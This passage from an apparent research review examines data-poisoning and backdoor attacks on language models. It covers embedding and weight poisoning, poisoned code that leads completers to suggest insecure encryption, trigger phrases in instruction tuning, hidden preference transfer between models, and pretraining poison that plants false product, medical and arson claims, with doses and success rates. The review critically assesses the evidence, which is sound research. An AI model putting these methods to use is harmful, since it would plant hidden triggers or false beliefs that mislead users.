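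The 2020 experiments on hiding company names give some indication of how much context can preserve, though the counts are small. One recogniser used only word vectors, while the other also used characters and a contextual embedding. Under the heaviest attack, the number of company names labelled as companies fell from 5 to 1 for the first recogniser and from 12 to 6 for the second. The extra information helped but did not prevent serious damage, as the second recogniser mislabelled 19 company names as locations, up from 4. Schuster and colleagues poisoned only the static vectors, so the contextual features were clean, which they would not be in a poisoned language model.

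Confinement is also limited, because a language model is useful only if what it learns in one context carries over to others. A model that learns a fact from an encyclopedia article can often give it in answer to a question worded quite differently. An attacker can exploit this by writing about the word in the kinds of text where users will later mention it. This is easiest for a rare name, because little clean text contradicts the planted version. For common words, experiments at different scales are needed to measure how far clean data dilutes a fixed amount of poison. Confinement therefore protects better against strange text about familiar words than against fluent text about obscure ones.

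### How closely meaning follows the counts

Schuster and colleagues remark that contextual embeddings, taken "in expectation", still form a space with relations that do not depend on context, citing 2019 work by Tal Schuster, one of the team, and others. If that is right, a transformer might have an average meaning for each word that follows co-occurrence counts, and an attacker could shift that meaning.

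Early transformers did have such averages. Ethayarajh collected a word's vectors from many sentences and reduced them to one by taking their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. In 2020 Bommasani and colleagues tried a plain average and found it worked much better than giving the model the word on its own. Gupta and Jaggi (2021) described both methods in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* and tested the plain average on five collections of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They computed the averages from Wikipedia sentences using BERT, a 2018 transformer built for analysing text. The averages from BERT's best layer had a mean correlation of 0.54 with the human ratings, matching skip-gram vectors trained on the same text. When they trained static vectors to fit BERT's representations of the surrounding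 text, the correlation rose to 0.60. These models are old and small, but they show that a contextual model can contain a static embedding at least as good as an ordinary one.

A clear static pattern in the average of a word's representations is compatible with Ethayarajh's finding that one fixed vector explains less than 5% of their variation, because averaging removes most of the variation that comes from context. Suppose 5% of the variance comes from the word itself and 95% from the context, and the contexts are independent. In an average over 100 sentences, the contextual part shrinks to 0.95% of the original variance, so the word's own part makes up 84% of what remains. But the attack has to work on the particular sentence a user types, where the pattern can be weak, so a shift that is obvious in the average might hardly affect a single answer.

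Two papers from 2026 extend the link with co-occurrence to newer models. *Structure Before Collapse* traces it from word2vec to recent research on next-token prediction. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart observe that words close together in a taxonomy, such as "tree" and "plant", co-occur more often than words further apart. They prove that vectors fitted to such counts should vary first along broad divisions (animals against plants) and then along finer ones (birds against fish). To test this, they sample up to 5,000 small word trees per category from word2vec and Gemma 2B, a Google language model. The predicted pattern appears in both models' vectors, far more clearly than when the labels are shuffled.

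The Gemma result is weaker evidence about contextual meaning than it seems. Nava and Wyart used the model's unembedding table, which has one fixed vector per token and is used to turn the network's final output into probabilities. They also kept only words that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and unambiguous within the set they studied. These choices are sensible for a test of their theory, but they leave out words split into several tokens, ambiguous words and everything that the transformer blocks do with context, which is where a transformer differs from a static embedding. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that there is still no theory of how transformer training produces the pattern.

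Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence statistics predict how representations of months, historical years and US states are arranged inside a language model. How often two months appear together in a corpus depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and it follows mathematically that the representations of the months form a circle.

Studies of factual recall also suggest that co-occurrence in the training data affects a model's output. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) found that frequent co-occurrence can also cause errors, because models tend to favor a word that often appears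 with the subject over the correct answer. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

None of these correlations shows that a change in the counts would change the model in the expected way. In the 2020 paper, Schuster and colleagues calculated second-order proximity for 250,000 word pairs from two different tables and compared the estimates with distances in a skip-gram embedding trained on normal text. The correlation was 0.47 for the PMI table and only 0.29 for GloVe's table. Yet attacks on skip-gram planned with GloVe's table worked much better, bringing the median rank to 37, compared with 226 for the PMI table.

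The months are another case in which counts can predict geometry without giving control over it. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia table with 25,000 words and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because their associations with the many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to reconstruct it. An attacker who changed only the month–month counts would have achieved very little.

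The months experiment suggests that well-connected words are hard to move by editing a few obvious pairs. This is consistent with the success of the 2020 attack, which changes one word's associations with many others and so alters the evidence that survived the deletion. However, Karkada and colleagues made the deletion in a word embedding, so it is only a plausible guess that a transformer is similarly robust.

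Better evidence comes from experiments that change a transformer's training text. Kandpal and colleagues removed documents relevant to certain questions from a corpus and trained a new model on the rest, which was less accurate on those questions. Chang and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), inserted passages about invented facts while training continued on other text. Each exposure raised the probability the model assigned to the facts, though part of the gain later faded. Planted text can therefore change what a transformer predicts about a subject. But the passages were readable prose that stated facts, so the result supports same-goal transfer and leaves same-text transfer open. Because the facts were invented, the experiment also didn't test whether planted text can displace established ones.

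### Word lists and next-token prediction

The 2020 attack uses two kinds of sequences. Some contain only the attacked word and its target, to raise their first-order proximity. Others surround the attacked word with up to ten words chosen for their effect on second-order proximity. A GPT-style model would learn something different from each kind than GloVe does.

The two-word form of the attack repeats a pair of words to make them synonyms, but in a transformer it would more likely produce a stock phrase. GloVe counts "polar bear" as a co-occurrence of both words with each other, which pulls their embeddings together. A next-token predictor learns from the same phrase that "bear" often comes after "polar". That association may well show up in what the model writes, but it does not make the model treat the two words as similar in meaning.

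With the longer lists, the model has to predict each word from the unordered words before it. It can reduce its loss on these lists by memorising them or by learning which words tend to appear in such text. When a user later puts the attacked word in a grammatical sentence, the preceding tokens are quite different, so the model is unlikely to apply what it learned. GloVe uses the words on both sides of the attacked word equally, but a generative transformer predicts from left to right, which weakens the poison further. Words placed before the attacked word teach the model when to produce it, and only those placed after it affect what the model writes once it has read the word.

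However, transformers may pass through a stage in which word lists do work. The context table of Im and colleagues weights all preceding tokens equally, regardless of their distance or order. If a token has 200 others before it, each contributes 1/200 to the token's entry for that occurrence. At this stage, a list containing "pond" and "fish" would strengthen their association as much as a sentence of the same length would, provided that "pond" comes first. But the contribution is small compared with that in GloVe, which gives two adjacent words a full count of 1.

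Such a stage probably doesn't last. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) uses separate tokens for objects in a scene and the words that name them, and measures how much easier a word becomes to predict when its object is present. In child-directed speech, this benefit at first matched how often the two tokens co-occurred within stretches of 512 tokens, but later improvements diverged from those counts. Together with the drift in Pythia, this suggests that co-occurrence matters most at the start of training. Poison scattered evenly through a pretraining corpus would mostly arrive later, when the model distinguishes word lists from prose.

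The sequences that Schuster and colleagues adapted to get past the GPT-2 filter seem more likely to work on a transformer without changes. The best version still gave a median rank of 2 in skip-gram after a filter had discarded half of the genuine corpus. Its word order is closer to that of real text, so a transformer might apply more of what it learns from the sequences to ordinary sentences. But the attacker still chose the words for their effect on counts, and text can be locally fluent without making any claim about the attacked word. An attacker who can write real sentences would do better to state the claim directly.

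## Experiments on BERT, GPT-2 and instruction-tuned models

Pretraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have mostly attacked finished models, a small model trained on code, or the fine-tuning stage instead. None of the experiments below used the word sequences from the 2020 attack on embeddings, so none tests same-text transfer. The earliest ones test whether changing one word's vector can change what a transformer does, which same-text transfer would require. The later ones provide evidence about general exposure and, in part, same-goal transfer.

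### Changing a word's vector by hand

Many developers download BERT's weights from a public site and fine-tune them on their own data. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered an attacker who publishes an altered copy of these weights. The victim fine-tunes the copy on clean data to classify texts, for instance as positive or negative. The attacker wants the fine-tuned classifier to give a chosen label to any text containing a particular rare word. The attack's score is the share of test texts from other classes that receive this label when the word is added.

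One part of the method, "embedding surgery", edits a word's embedding directly, whereas the 2020 attack changes embeddings by altering the corpus. It replaces the rare word's row in the input embedding table with the average of the rows for ten words associated with the desired label, such as words of praise. The full method also retrains the rest of the model on poisoned examples, using a procedure meant to make the attack survive later fine-tuning.

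With standard fine-tuning settings, the full method made the model classify 100% of negative film-review sentences as positive, while accuracy on clean text was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an unaltered model. Attacks on spam detection were less successful. At best, about 60% of spam messages passed as harmless without a collapse in normal performance. Kurita and colleagues suspect this is because spam contains too many other strong signals.

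One test used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which erase more of the attack. In this test, the full method changed 50–63% of the labels and embedding surgery alone changed 30–39%, compared with 6% in an unaltered model. Moving a word's vector close to those of positive words therefore affects how BERT classifies whole sentences, but most sentences kept their label when embedding surgery was used alone.

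A single embedding row can do much more if the attacker chooses its values freely. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) used gradient descent to search for the vector that most reliably produced the desired label, and left every other weight in BERT unchanged. Any text without the chosen word therefore gets the same prediction as before. The altered row changed the label of 100% of the eligible test sentences in one film-review collection and 99% in another, where the reviews are much longer. After three passes of fine-tuning on clean data, the rates were still above 98%.

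An attacker who plants text in the corpus could hardly aim for such a vector, because it is unrelated to the vectors of real words. Planted text could more plausibly move a word to the average vector of ten words of praise, but that average had a much weaker effect.

These experiments partly answer the objection that the transformer blocks above the embedding table can compensate for a shifted word vector. The blocks did not compensate here, but fine-tuning gave them little training signal to do so. As Kurita and colleagues point out, a rare word hardly appears in the fine-tuning data, so its vector barely changes. In pretraining, clean uses of the word would provide that signal.

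Kurita and colleagues also tried the names of five technology companies in place of rare words. The classifier labeled every negative test sentence positive when it contained one of the names, and clean accuracy was 92%. An established name can therefore serve as a trigger, at least in a classifier with only two labels. But the attacker in both papers edits the weights, so the results do not establish even general exposure, which requires the attack to work through planted text.

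### Poisoned code for a GPT-2 completer

Roei Schuster and Vitaly Shmatikov, who worked on the 2020 embedding attack, soon moved on to generative models. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked programs that suggest how to finish a line of code. They tried to make the program recommend an insecure option whenever a programmer faces a particular security decision. The three insecure options were a weak encryption mode, an obsolete connection protocol and too few iterations in password-based encryption. The attacker never touches the programmer's file, so the basic attack is untriggered poisoning in this report's terms.

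The experiments tested two kinds of attacker access. In the first, planted files were added to a corpus of 2,800 popular GitHub repositories, and a GPT-2 model was trained on the combined files in a single pass. Some of its token embeddings came from the ordinary English GPT-2. In the second, a code-completion model already trained on clean code was fine-tuned on the planted files alone. The table gives the share of test files in which the model's first suggestion was the insecure option.

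| Insecure option | Clean model | Poisoned corpus | Altered finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Obsolete protocol | 2.2% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Too few iterations | 0.6% | 77.4% | 100.0% |

The poisoned-corpus results matter more, because there the attacker controls only text, which is mixed with clean code during training. These results are nearly as high as those from altering the finished model, although the model trained on the poisoned corpus gave the low iteration count an average probability of 24.5%, compared with 100% for the altered model. Poisoning the corpus did not reduce the code completer's general accuracy.

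The attack used about 800 to 1,600 planted files for each of its three aims. Only 2% of the repositories, or about 56, contained any code that chose a mode for the AES cipher, so the planted examples of that choice probably outnumbered the genuine ones. If so, the experiment is more like an attack on a rare word than on a common one, and its high success rates are roughly what next-token training should produce.

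A second version of the attack bears on whether a planted association stays within the contexts where a transformer learned it. Schuster, Song and colleagues wanted the insecure suggestion to appear only in one chosen project's code, so they planted counterexamples with a secure choice for all other code. When they altered the finished model, the insecure option came first in 70–74% of the chosen projects' files and in less than 1% of other files. When they poisoned the corpus instead, the figures were 38–50% and 22–25%, so the association spread widely despite the counterexamples. The two methods used different planted files, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference. The spread would still suit an attacker who wants to change how a model treats a word everywhere.

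The untargeted corpus attack was less effective on the other completer in the study, an older recurrent network called Pythia (unrelated to the open language model of the same name). The weak encryption mode never became Pythia's first suggestion. An attack that works on one next-token predictor therefore may not work on another.

The GPT-2 result demonstrates general exposure and comes close to same-goal transfer, since the attack affects ordinary inputs from people who don't know about it. However, the attack changed which option the model predicts after a particular kind of code. Nobody tested whether the model treated the insecure option as equivalent to the secure one in other respects, and the attack did not use the co-occurrence formula.

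### A hundred examples in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning a model on many tasks at once, each phrased as a written instruction with sample answers. Developers often collect these examples from users or public contributors, so an attacker can submit poisoned ones. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) investigated whether poisoned examples in a few tasks can change how a model handles a phrase in tasks the attacker did not poison.

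"Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning" (Wan et al., 2023) fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 on ten datasets for judging sentiment or detecting abusive language, five of which contained poisoned examples with a trigger phrase. T5 generates text, but unlike a GPT-style model, it has a separate encoder that reads the input in both directions. The researchers then inserted the trigger phrase into negative texts from thirteen other datasets and counted how often the model labelled them as positive.

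A three-billion-parameter model mislabelled 92.8% of the test texts when its training data included 100 planted examples with false labels. When the planted labels had to be correct, the rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Most of the experiments made a film character's name positive, although the paper's abstract describes giving phrases a consistent negative polarity. The one reported test in the negative direction reached 81%.

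The attack also worked on a phrase that is itself an insult. Wan and colleagues conclude that 100 examples can overwrite what a model learned about a phrase from a huge amount of pretraining text. The data fit a more modest explanation equally well. The model may have learned to give the favourable label when it sees the phrase, while retaining what it had learned about the phrase being an insult. Distinguishing the two would require asking the model to explain the phrase or use it in a sentence, but the experiment measured only labels.

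The goal of a second set of tests was to make the model fail at any task when the input contained the phrase. The model often replied with a single character, which is expected of a backdoor and is little evidence about meaning. The first set is closer to same-goal transfer because the phrase changed how the model judged otherwise normal sentences across many tasks.

Larger models were more vulnerable in the first set but less vulnerable in the second. In the first, with 100 correctly labelled examples, the error rate was 24.8% for a model with 770 million parameters and more than twice that for one with three billion. In the second, the smallest model lost an average of 36.9 points, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0.

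#### The bag-of-words approximation

Calculating how each candidate example would affect an 11-billion-parameter model was too expensive. Wan and colleagues instead reasoned from a much simpler model, a linear classifier that sees a text as a "bag" of words and short phrases and ignores where they stand. Its probability that a text is positive is

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where xᵢ is the number of times phrase i occurs, wᵢ is the weight of that phrase, and σ is the same function as in skip-gram. If the model trains on a text labelled positive, the weight of phrase i rises in proportion to xᵢ(1 − p). The increase is largest when the phrase occurs often and the model currently considers the text negative. Wan and colleagues ranked existing texts on these two properties, but estimated p with a real instruction-tuned model, so only part of the calculation is linear.

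This is the poisoning attack on transformers most similar to the formula that Schuster and colleagues used against static embeddings. Both replace a training run with a calculation that depends on counts and largely ignores word order, and both let an attacker choose text in advance without access to the victim's model.

The 2020 formula estimates how close two words will be after training, so an attacker can use it to decide when to stop adding text. The ranking used by Wan and colleagues estimates how much one example would change one weight in a classifier that the victim does not use. An attacker can use it to order candidate examples, but not to decide how many are enough. The ranking also links a phrase to a label, which the attacker must supply with each example, whereas the 2020 formula links two words and needs only plain text.

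It is also unclear how much the ranking helped. With 100 falsely labelled examples, the error rate on abusive-language tasks was 70.7% when the examples were chosen by ranking and 37.7% when they were chosen at random. On sentiment tasks, random examples were more effective, producing an error rate of 83.8% against 69.2% for ranked ones. Wan and colleagues present their results as evidence that linear models can approximate language models, but these figures only partly support this. They fit better with the idea that an attacker has less need of a formula when they can state the desired association openly, here by attaching a label.

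### Phantom Transfer

In the attacks described so far, the planted text contained the word or choice that the attacker wanted to influence. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one language model, the teacher, to favour a certain entity and to answer a large set of everyday instructions briefly. They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the entity, or in which another model detected favourable sentiment towards it. They then trained other models, the students, on the remaining answers, which look like examples of how to answer briefly.

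The four main entities were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing of the relevant kind and counted how often it named the entity. Students trained on answers from a neutral teacher almost never did. GPT-4.1, trained on answers by Google's Gemma 3 with a random tenth of them removed, named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the United Kingdom 50% and Stalin 33%. The effect also appeared in students from other model families, but its size varied widely. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma 4 named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

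The attack goes beyond what the 2020 method could do, because in GloVe a text that never contains a word adds nothing to that word's co-occurrence counts and can move its vector only indirectly, by moving the vectors of other words. By the definition used here, the result counts as same-goal transfer during fine-tuning, because the students treat a familiar name differently when asked a plain question. But naming the United Kingdom as a favourite country reflects a changed preference, not a misunderstanding of what the United Kingdom is.

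#### What carries the preference

Draganov and colleagues do not know why their attack, Phantom Transfer, works. They started from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference, such as one for owls, from strings of numbers. Earlier researchers found that this largely fails when the teacher and student come from different model families, and suggested that it depends on shared starting weights. Phantom Transfer works across families, so it needs another explanation.

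They tentatively suggest that different models learn similar associations in pretraining between an entity and subtle habits of wording and framing. These habits would appear in the answers of a teacher that favours the entity, and a student would respond to them. If this is correct, the effect would be loosely related to second-order proximity, since shared contexts would provide the link even though the entity's name is absent. Two findings are consistent with this explanation. Answers to open-ended requests, which leave room for style, transferred the preference better than answers to narrower ones. The preference also survived when another model reworded every answer.

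However, the rewording weakened the effect more than the paper's description of the reductions as "marginal" suggests. With the rewording, the rate for Stalin in GPT-4.1 was 8%, compared with 33% with the random removal, and the rate for Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini was 24%, compared with 78%. Only part of the signal therefore seems to lie in the exact wording.

Draganov and colleagues call the result of another test confusing. Instead of instructing the teacher to favour an entity, they produced the same effect with a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the teacher's internal activations. They did not filter the teacher's answers, which praised the entity openly. Yet in most settings fewer than 20% of the students' replies named the entity or something closely related to it. If favourable wording were all that mattered, these answers should have worked better than the filtered text.

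Draganov and colleagues also trained a small model to tell from an answer which of the four entities the teacher had favoured, if any. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possibilities. Discarding the answers it flagged eliminated the Stalin effect in GPT-4.1 Mini but left rates of 34–56% for the other three entities. The text evidently contains a detectable signal, at least a faint one, but they say that identifying the features responsible remains an open question, so an attacker who wanted to write such text by hand for the web would not know what to include.

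### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The three experiments with planted text differ greatly from web pretraining in how much of the data is poisoned and when in training the poison appears.

| Experiment | Planted material | Passes over the data | Clean training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster, Song and colleagues, poisoned corpus | 800–1,600 files per aim, among 2,800 repositories | 1 | None, but clean code throughout |
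| Wan and colleagues, 100 examples | About 2% of examples | 10 | None |
| Draganov and colleagues, main tests | 100% of examples | 2 | None |

Fine-tuning uses far less clean data than pretraining. A hundred examples are about 2% of the set that Wan and colleagues used, whereas a hundred web pages would be a tiny share of a pretraining corpus. Whether the share matters depends on the attacker's goal. Clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to counteract the planted behaviour, but it regularly involves preferences and common words, so it can counteract attempts to change those. The results in Phantom Transfer fit this explanation. Its attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, so success followed the share of poison rather than the count.

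Repeated passes over the same data also inflate fine-tuning results. In the main experiment of Wan and colleagues, the error rate rose from 21.4% after two passes to 92.8% after ten. Developers who pretrain on web text usually remove duplicates and train on most of it once or a few times, so an attacker would have to plant more text to make up for the missing repetition.

In both fine-tuning studies, the researchers trained the model on the poison last and tested it immediately afterwards. A pretraining attacker cannot arrange this, because text planted in a web corpus is followed by a great deal of clean text and then by post-training. Kurita and colleagues did fine-tune on clean data after their attack. Their rare trigger words hardly occurred in that data, yet a higher learning rate alone cut the success rate from 100% to 65%. Clean training would probably do more to undo an attack on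 a common word.

Yet poison in pretraining could sometimes have a larger effect than fine-tuning results suggest. Poison in fine-tuning must overcome what the model has already learned about a familiar word, while poison in pretraining can introduce a new name before the model has learned anything else about it. The GPT-2 code experiment avoids the problems of repetition and of showing the model poison last, but it used a small model and tested a coding decision that appeared in few of the clean files.

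## False beliefs planted in pretraining text without a trigger

Two studies added slanted or false claims to pretraining text without a trigger, then tested how the finished models handled questions on the same subjects. These experiments come closer than any others on transformers to changing what a word means for everyone who uses the model.

### Preferences and false facts in OLMo models

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained language models from scratch on poisoned text. The models follow the design of OLMo, an open model family, and have 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion or 7 billion parameters. Each trained on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, or about 5% as many tokens as OLMo's full training run. The team then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference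 optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens (100 million) were poison, placed at random positions in the corpus. The poison consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant, written in the chat formats of five other models. The attacker doesn't know which format the victim will use, so the planted behaviour has to carry over to a new one.

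Three of the four attacks were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The fourth, belief manipulation, had no trigger and was meant to change the model's answers for every user.

For belief manipulation, Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that differ in some factual respect, such as height or date of birth. They picked the target at random in each product pair, for instance Citroen over Renault, and chose the wrong answer as the target in each factual pair, for instance that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. GPT-4o then wrote 50 questions about each pair, each with one answer favouring the target and one favouring the alternative. They put 40 of the questions into the poison with the answers that favoured the target, and kept the other ten for testing.

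The test counts the attack as successful on a question if the model assigns a higher probability to the prewritten answer that favours the target than to the one that favours the alternative. This needs no human judge, but it does not show what the model would write on its own, which might be neither answer.

After both stages of post-training, poisoned models of all five sizes favoured the targets more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues plot the increase on a scale that runs to 25 percentage points. Because they picked the favoured products at random, a clean model should prefer them about half the time. Even with a gain of 25 points, a poisoned model would still prefer the other product in about a quarter of comparisons.

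Model size had no clear effect on belief manipulation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little training for a pattern to appear.

The paper gives an example instead of a rate for the models before post-training, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect post-training removed. In the example, the 7-billion-parameter model recommended HP printers over Epson printers for high-volume work and added reasons, such as HP's wider range. "Persistent" in the title means only that a measurable difference from clean models remained after post-training.

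When asked after post-training whether Texas is larger than California, the same model repeated the planted claim that it is not. In that answer, it supported the claim with invented areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. Texas is actually more than one and a half times as large as California.

One reason to be careful with these results is that the models had learned little. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, the clean 7-billion-parameter model scored 25%, about the same as guessing, while the fully trained OLMo of that size scored 37%. A model that has barely learned a fact, such as which of two mountains is taller, is easier to mislead about it than one that has learned it well.

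The poison would also be highly repetitive. A hundred pairs with 40 questions each make only 4,000 different exchanges, so a budget of 100 million tokens allows 25,000 tokens for each. The published example about Citroen and Renault is some 20 words long. Even with chat formatting, an exchange of that length would have to appear hundreds of times to fill 25,000 tokens. Deduplication could remove many of these copies, but Zhang and colleagues did not run their poison through it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work on pretraining poison for ignoring how data curation affects planted text.

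#### The three backdoors

The gibberish attack was the strongest. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity under another model, Llama 3, was above 100. After post-training, up to 100% of replies were gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger, and without it the poisoned models looked the same as clean ones. This was the only attack they tried at lower poisoning rates. It still worked when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, and at 0.01% it was about as effective as at 0.1%.

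The prompt-repeating attack also survived post-training. It extracted more of the prompt from the larger models than a handcrafted attack did from clean models, but less from the smallest model.

The attack on safety training failed. The 2024 version of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* said that the backdoor does not persist through safety training, but the published version says that the models never learned to answer harmful requests coherently, so safety training had little to remove.

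### Medical misinformation in the Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced part of the Pile, a popular public training corpus, with AI-generated articles containing medical misinformation, and examined models trained on the altered text. A summary from NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the work, misleadingly describes the misinformation as injected into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. The attack changed a training corpus and did not alter those existing models.

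The larger of their attacks covered 60 medical topics. According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, each topic appears in the Pile well over 200,000 times on average, so replacing even half a percent of the mentions requires more than 1,000 false ones per topic. Models trained on the poisoned data were far more likely to produce misinformation about the 60 topics. They also generated more harmful content than a clean model about medical concepts the attack had not targeted.

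In a smaller attack that targeted only vaccines, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that harmful content rose by 4.8%. This figure is the increase over the clean model, not the share of the poisoned model's answers that were harmful.

Alber and colleagues used a blinded clinical review to judge whether generated passages were harmful, as Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. This review is closer to a user's experience than Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two fixed sentences, because it rates what the model writes. However, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an overview of medical uses of language models, describes the test prompts as adversarial. If they were worded to draw out harmful answers, the increase in harmful answers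 could be smaller for a typical patient's question.

#### Why benchmarks missed the poison

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models. A later experiment by Tian and Rizoiu suggests why. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on false statements about the spleen, and it then gave reversed answers to all 12 of their questions about where the organ lies. They also tested it on MMLU, a general benchmark in which only six of the 14,042 questions mention the spleen. Two of these ask about its location, and the model answered both correctly. Its total score was only 0.2 points below that of a model trained the same way on true statements.

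A benchmark can therefore miss a planted falsehood if it has few questions on the subject or if its multiple-choice questions don't reveal the error.

#### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead, using biomedical knowledge graphs to detect and filter harmful ones. These graphs are databases of relations between medical entities, such as a drug and the disease it treats.

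*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the results as 91.9% recall, 81.3% precision and an F1 score of 85.7%. The filter thus caught about 92 of every 100 harmful items, and about 19 of every 100 items it flagged were harmless. (The numbers do not quite fit together. With that precision and recall, F1 would be 86.3%, so one of them may be a misprint.)

The filter leaves the model itself unchanged. It also requires an agreed list of true relations, which medicine largely has. No such list covers whether Citroen offers better roadside assistance than Renault, or what people ought to associate with a company's name.

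### From the planted claim to related questions

Shifting a word's vector in a static embedding affects every use of the word, but planting a false claim about it in a transformer might not. Zhang and colleagues tested new questions, but each compared the same two things as the planted questions. They did not ask, for instance, which printer to buy without naming HP or Epson. The medical study found effects on untargeted concepts, but these could be inferences from the false claims or a sign that the models had become less reliable about medicine in general.

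Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a planted fact affects decisions that depend on it. They continued training eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on sentences that gave some countries a false capital, such as Berlin for France. For comparison, they trained other copies in the same way on true sentences. The poisoned models assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one in 96–100% of cases.

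They then had the models take part in a guessing game that appeared nowhere in the training text. Eight cards each show a city, including the true capital and the planted one. The model does not see the cards. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. Because the rule never changes, any difference in the chosen card comes from the model's answers. These are the results for five of the eight models, in per cent:

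| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital: clean → poisoned | Game picks true capital: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

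Seven of the eight models still picked the true capital most of the time, although nearly all their direct answers were false. The planted sentence had changed how the models completed similar sentences much more than how they used the fact.

The game's rule exaggerates this gap somewhat because it corrects any single wrong answer. The false capital usually wins only if the model gives the answer that fits it on at least three of the four questions that separate the two cities. But even on a single separating question, before the rule is applied, the poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the answer that fits the false capital on 42% of boards, compared with 27–29% for clean models.

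The poison also caused errors with no obvious connection to it. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10 points, so most of the additional mistakes were other cities. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy fell only on the questions that separate the two capitals. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can return a third city. This may also partly explain why the medical models became worse on topics that nobody had poisoned.

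These models received far more poison than an attacker on the web could supply. At this dose, false sentences made up about 35% of the training tokens for the two smallest models. Even so, most decisions did not follow the planted fact.

#### A planted story about bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation and a smaller dose. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related matters and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu continued training Qwen2.5-1.5B on text in which passages from the posts made up 1.76% of the tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

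The poisoned models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 assertions. This result counts as same-goal transfer.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests. To find out whether the number or the legal wording caused the false assertions, Tian and Rizoiu varied each separately. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson led to false assertions in 58% of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave 183 but mentioned charges instead of arrests led to none. The models had learned to connect the fires with arson arrests separately from learning the number.

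The experiment is small. The three poisoned models, which differed only in their random seeds, made the assertion in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. The poison also came at the end of their training, and no post-training followed, so the result is weaker evidence about pretraining than those of the two studies that trained on 100 billion tokens.

#### Correcting a planted fact

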